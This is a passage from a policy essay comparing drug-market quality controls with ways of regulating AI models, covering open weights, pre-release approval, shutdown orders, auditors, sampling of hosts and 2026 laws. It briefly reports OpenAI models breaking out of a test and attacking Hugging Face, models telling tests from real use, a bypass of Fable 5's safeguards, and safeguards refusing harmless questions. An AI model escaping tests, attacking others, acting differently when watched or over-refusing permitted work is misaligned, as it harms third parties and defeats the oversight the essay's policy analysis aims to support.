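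Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and careful training cannot fully prevent this. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. Even a perfect score on a refusal test would indicate limited protection, because a determined attacker can alter the weights instead of using jailbreaks.

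A person who runs a model privately also avoids the developer's other defences. Developers of closed models can filter requests, notice suspicious patterns and close accounts, although they sometimes fail.

Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release. OpenAI received SecureBio's first findings about GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and provided updated versions a week later, before the model's public release. If the problem had appeared after the release, OpenAI could have changed the model on its servers for every customer at once. Z.ai can publish a safer GLM-5.2, but it can't delete the copies people already have, whereas a drug company can ask pharmacies to return a bad batch.

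### The case for open weights

The same access lets outsiders check a model thoroughly. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without relying on Z.ai to provide the right version, and its copy will behave the same way next year, whereas a closed model can change without notice. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers on biology questions. Most results were stable over a month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. That was probably an improvement for users, but a change for the worse could also go unannounced.

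The figure also shows how much safeguards can hinder legitimate users, since the model had previously failed to answer most of the harmless questions. Safeguards can also hurt people who are defending themselves against an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model with looser safeguards, after the safeguards on leading US models interfered.

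Outsiders can repair an open model as well as inspect it. The cloud company Ubicloud found that Claude Opus 4.8 was safer than three open-weight models, partly because the open models' reasoning sometimes contained material that their final answers withheld. A company that runs one of these models can filter the reasoning before anyone sees it. Mistral argues that businesses can build whatever controls they need into open models, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

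These arguments are strongest for reliability and for attacks that harm the customer, because the customer then has a reason to fix the problem. They are much weaker for misuse, because the filters a hospital adds to its copy of a model do nothing to stop a criminal from removing the filters on another copy.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. GLM-5.2's cyber skills only matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Defenders of open release can argue that as long as open models stay behind, companies can use stronger closed models to find and fix their software flaws first. But four months is a short time to repair much of the world's software, and Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 a month later.

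## Which drug-market rules could work for AI models

Regulators, buyers and insiders use seven main checks on drug quality that might also work for AI models. These checks would be easiest to apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they are large, well known and usually keep their model weights private. Open-weight developers lose control of a model once they release it, and low-margin hosts run models they didn't train and may have few assets.

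| Check on drugs | AI counterpart, and who would run it | Frontier developer | Open-weight developer | Low-margin host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Tests and a veto before release, by a government agency | Yes | Only before release | Only by banning unapproved models |
| Unannounced inspection | Access to records, staff and machines, by officials or licensed auditors | Yes | If within the regulator's reach | Yes, but buying answers is cheaper |
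| Named certifier | An expert with a legal duty who signs for each release | Yes | For the original version | For each change to its service |
| Official sampling | Anonymous purchases, by a public laboratory | Partly | Yes, by downloading the model | Yes |
| Tested purchasing | Contracts that require test results, by large buyers and marketplaces | Yes | Through its paying customers | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | A share of any fine, paid through the courts | Yes | If it can be fined | Weakly |
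| Exclusion from the market | Shutdown orders by governments, delisting by marketplaces | Yes | Not for copies already downloaded | Yes, unless it reopens under a new name |

### Where drugs and models differ

Europe requires every batch of a drug to be certified because batches can differ. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so differences come from how each host runs them. Hosts should therefore be mainly responsible for the AI equivalent of batch control, and they have to repeat it whenever they change their software.

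A drug laboratory compares a tablet with a written specification. An auditor can similarly check a host against the original model, but there is no agreed reference for a safe model. A regulator can require a tablet to contain at least 90 per cent of its labelled dose, but nobody has established what share of jailbreaks a model should resist, or which ones.

The people a model harms are often not its users. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that employers, police forces, banks and healthcare providers often use AI on people less powerful than themselves. Those people may not know a model was involved, so they can't complain about it or switch to a better one, and checks that depend on dissatisfied customers do little to protect them.

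Checks before release matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, and penalties afterwards achieve less, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer can still withdraw a wrongly approved closed model once someone notices the mistake.

### Approval before sale

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they can't sell without approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

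Drug companies earn most of their profit from their newest products, so even rich ones want the regulator's goodwill when they next apply for approval. This incentive should be at least as strong for frontier developers, whose models usually lead the market for only a few months. It doesn't discipline hosts, because they never apply for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the company, measure the main risks, check whether the tests took place, and detect anyone who sells without approval. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well.

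A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers and hosts can change how dangerous a model is by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator too many applications to review, but requiring it for none would let someone get a harmless version approved and then alter it. Evidence about models is also harder to combine, because reports may concern many different versions, whereas thousands of patients take the same drug.

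Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics on it. With AI, some harms have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the failure of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis to include a large enough fall in house prices. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, Bengio and colleagues report, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

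A regulator also has to check that companies do the tests they promise, which even the FDA struggles to do. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Financial regulators rely on a much larger staff, with more than 60,000 bank examiners in the United States in 2022.

Some features of frontier AI make approval easier. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an unreported project, and high costs keep the number of developers small. But cheaper training methods could bring in many small developers, and regulators may have no authority over developers abroad. A model can also cause harm before anyone sells it, for example if thieves copy the weights, so the approval process might have to start before training.

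Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the biggest obstacles to an approval system for AI, but they don't think one is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 only let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Congress added a requirement for review before sale in the 1930s and for proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI law could develop the same way, starting with reports and inspections. They acknowledge that with this approach, the worst harm could come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

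The approval process for generic drugs may suit companies that host AI models better than the process for new drugs. A host would only have to show that its version answers like the developer's, which auditors already know how to test. This would protect customers from a degraded copy, but not from faults in the original.

The AI Now Institute emphasises what the public learns from drug approval. Companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, and the agency publishes some of it along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. The institute wants AI developers to document how their systems work and what benefits they offer, since a regulator can't weigh harms against unmeasured benefits. Benefits are difficult to measure for general-purpose models because developers rarely make specific, testable claims about them.

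Drug regulation also relies on doctors, insurers and whistleblowers to catch problems that reviewers miss. AI has few people in comparable positions, and no profession with a duty to the people a model affects. An agency with the FDA's legal powers would therefore probably achieve less with AI than the FDA does with drugs.

### The objections to an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House chief of staff soon softened this statement. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, argues that approval would delay benefits, favour large companies and restrict speech.

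The essay's main example is the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. By some estimates, delays in approving beta blockers, the family of drugs that includes propranolol, caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay blames the incentives of officials, who are criticised when an approved drug does harm but rarely when people die waiting for one.

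This is a strong argument against slow approval, but the essay exaggerates how slow approval of AI would have to be. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a model often stays current. The drug figure covers everything from discovery onwards, and FDA review is only part of that. A 30-day government test would take up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's 10 to 15 months. That would be a real loss, particularly if the model helps people find diseases or fix software flaws, but much smaller than the loss from a ten-year delay.

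The objection about large companies applies directly to a market with falling prices. Suppose approval costs $10 million per model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 80 minutes, while for Z.ai it would be almost a tenth of its 2025 revenue. A regulator could exempt small companies, but then it would not check the companies with the least money to spend on safety. If approval drove some small companies out, buyers would pay higher prices, but the survivors would then have more to lose by cutting quality.

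The essay also argues that making developers of text-producing tools wait for permission to release them would unconstitutionally restrict speech, a question for the courts. It supports voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats. The disagreement is therefore over whether the government should be able to refuse a release.

### Exclusion from the market

The AI counterpart of an import ban is an order to switch a model off. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes the first prominent case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models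 for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

The episode showed that a government can take a closed model off the market within hours. The FDA hesitated to ban drugs from important factories because patients had no alternative, but many of Fable 5's customers could switch to another company's model the same day. An AI regulator may therefore find it easier to be strict, at least until hospitals or power companies depend on one model.

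The order was poorly designed as a deterrent, though, because the government had published no criteria, so companies could not know what would trigger a penalty. The Atlantic Council article recommends public criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown.

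The shutdown seems to have affected approval as well. Ten days before it, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models are covered. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

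On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government cleared a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration on many issues, but these events support its argument fairly well.

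The White House finalised the scheme in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secrecy removes much of the value of approval, because companies can't prepare for tests they don't know about and the public learns nothing from the results.

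A shutdown order would be much less effective for an open-weight model. The government could order domestic hosts to stop offering the model, which would cut off most paying customers, but people could still run private copies. A marketplace can delist a host in minutes, but a host with no brand to protect can return under another name, so effective exclusion requires some form of registration.

### Inspectors and named certifiers

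An inspector at a frontier developer could read the original test records, question the staff who ran the tests, and compare the results with what the company published. Unannounced visits would matter for the same reason as in a drug factory. At a company that hosts models, an inspector could see which weights were loaded and why answers had become worse. Buying answers from the host and testing them is cheaper and reveals that something is wrong, but it often doesn't show whether the host made a mistake or deliberately cut costs.

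The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would create something close to this for the largest developers. Each would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The assessors could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to alert the government within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

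The developer would choose and presumably pay its assessor, which would create the same conflict of interest that exists between a European drug importer and its Qualified Person. To limit this conflict, the bill would have the Commerce Department license the assessors and the GAO report on their independence every year. But the assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard so vague that two honest assessors could easily disagree.

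A Qualified Person for AI would be a named expert who signs a statement before each release and can lose their career for signing a false one. The expert could certify that the company ran the tests it says it ran, reported all the results and released the version it tested. A signature on those points might have stopped some of Ranbaxy's false reports. The expert could not honestly certify that a model is safe, because there is no agreed standard of safety.

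An open-weight developer's certificate would cover only the original version of the model, not altered ones. A host's certifier would confirm after each software change that the service still matched the original model. A full-time expert could be too expensive for a small host. A host with annual sales of $5 million and a 3 per cent margin earns $150,000, which a single senior salary could use up. Several hosts could share a certifier, as long as none of them provided most of that person's income.

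### Rewards for insiders

A whistleblower reward like the one Dinesh Thakur received in the Ranbaxy case could go to AI company employees who reveal invented test results or a secretly substituted model. The False Claims Act might already apply if the customer is a federal agency, because the seller would be charging the government for something it did not receive.

Rewards for informants fit frontier developers best, because they have many employees who see the test results and enough money to pay large fines. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer concealed a failed test for 100 days and paid the maximum, a 21 per cent share, like Thakur's, would be $21 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career. If a host owned only $1 million, the same share would be at most $210,000. A small host may also have only a few employees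 who could have known about a violation.

### A public laboratory that samples 20 hosts

Official sampling works particularly well for hosts, and a worked example with invented numbers shows how much difference it could make.

Suppose 100 hosts sell the same open-weight models, slightly more than the number on OpenRouter at the end of 2025. Serving a model properly costs 1.00 per unit, serving a degraded version costs 0.80, and interest is 10 per cent a year, or about 0.8 per cent a month. Without a laboratory, customers have a 1 per cent chance each month of discovering that a host is cheating, and they all leave if they do. The lowest price that keeps the host honest is then

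1.00 + (0.8/1) × 0.20 = 1.16.

Now suppose a public laboratory picks 20 of the 100 hosts at random each month and tests them through ordinary customer accounts. Each test catches a cheating host 84 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 1 per cent of the time. The laboratory reports a host only if it also fails a second test, so it confirms 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71 per cent, of the cheating hosts it samples. As it samples a fifth of the market, a cheating host has a 14 per cent chance of exposure each month. Discoveries by customers raise this to about 15 per cent, and the price falls to

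1.00 + (0.8/15) × 0.20 = 1.01.

The necessary margin falls from 16 per cent of cost to about 1 per cent, which even a host in a very competitive market could probably earn. The table shows what happens if some of the assumptions fail.

| Situation | Chance of discovery per month | Average time until discovery | Lowest price that keeps a host honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 1% | 100 months | 1.16 |
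| Laboratory samples 20 of 100 hosts | 15% | 7 months | 1.01 |
| Same, but the host recognises half of the audits | 8% | 13 months | 1.02 |
| Same as the second row, but only half of the customers leave | 15% | 7 months | 1.22 |

The scheme still works with a fair amount of evasion. If a host recognised half of the audits and served the real model for those, the necessary margin would still be only 2 per cent. Customers who ignore the results are a much bigger problem. If half of them stay with a host that has been caught cheating, the price has to be 1.22. Testing more often hardly helps, since the price would still have to be 1.20 even if the laboratory caught every cheating host within a month.

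If customers don't leave, a fine could penalize the host instead. For a host that earns no margin, the fine would need to be about 1.3 months' sales with the laboratory in place, compared with 20 months' sales without it. Few small hosts could pay the larger fine, but many could put down a deposit of six weeks' sales when they registered. The deposit would also make it expensive to close and reopen under another name, although it would keep out some honest newcomers.

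If errors are random and the laboratory reports a host only after a second failure, it would wrongly report one about once in 40 years at 240 audits a year. But an honest host with unusual settings would probably fail both times, so the laboratory should ask for an explanation before publishing.

At 16 cents an audit, roughly what one research team paid to test fairly small models, the laboratory would spend at most $6.40 a month per model on buying the answers. Staff and the computers needed to run the original would cost much more, especially for a model as large as Kimi K3.

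The laboratory could also give hosts its testing software so they can find their own mistakes. This would lower the cost of being honest and also make cheating riskier. It would act as a small subsidy, and in Tsoy's model subsidies can raise both safety training and profits, though at public expense.

Sampling would be less useful against weakened safeguards. The laboratory could send harmful requests and check whether a host's version refuses fewer of them than the original does. But many customers would not leave a host over weaker safeguards, so even a high profit margin would not give the host enough reason to maintain them. The laboratory's findings would therefore have to lead to a fine or exclusion. With a closed model, outsiders have no original for comparison. The laboratory could detect that answers had changed since last month, but it could not tell whether the model being served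 was the one the developer had tested before release.

### Buyers who ask for tests

Large buyers could use the laboratory's results or pay for their own tests, as Kaiser Permanente does for some generics. OpenRouter offers a mild version of this by letting users choose hosts by the accuracy of their tool calls. If a marketplace removed any host that failed twice, most of that host's customers would leave without having to read a report, which would bring the price in the example back towards 1.01.

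Most companies that use AI have too little bargaining power to demand much. The AI Now Institute notes that smaller companies depend on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, while those companies depend little on them. Governments have more bargaining power because they buy a lot, and they have more reason than private customers to care about harm to third parties. A government could refuse to buy from any developer or host that had not passed tests of its safeguards, and it would not need new powers to ban anything.

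Purchasing rules affect an open-weight developer only if it sells something, because a company that gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere has no contract to lose.

### What the law contains in December 2026

Governments have so far relied mainly on disclosure and incident reports. The table lists the main laws and one of the most detailed US bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Drug-market checks it contains |
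|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026 | Official evaluation of a model, exclusion from the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers, but no rewards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None in full; it relies on published safety plans and incident reports |
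| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits, licensed assessors, temporary exclusion |

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

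The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a serious penalty for a large developer. The Commission's evaluations resemble inspections, though the developer usually knows about them.

SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The RAISE Act is similar but gives developers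 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would require an annual independent audit for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The continuous outside assessment would apply only above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and the developer could challenge the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

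Other proposals in Congress overlap with this one. A draft published in June included independent assessors and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

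A federal law could also remove some existing checks. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and its sponsors aimed this at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Developers would then have one set of rules, but states could no longer add stricter ones if the federal standard were weak.

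These laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly regulate whoever trained the model. They generally don't cover a host that only runs someone else's weights, even if it runs the model badly. Size thresholds also exempt some of the developers with the least money to spend on safety, and a developer that learns to train a capable model with less computing may drop below the threshold.
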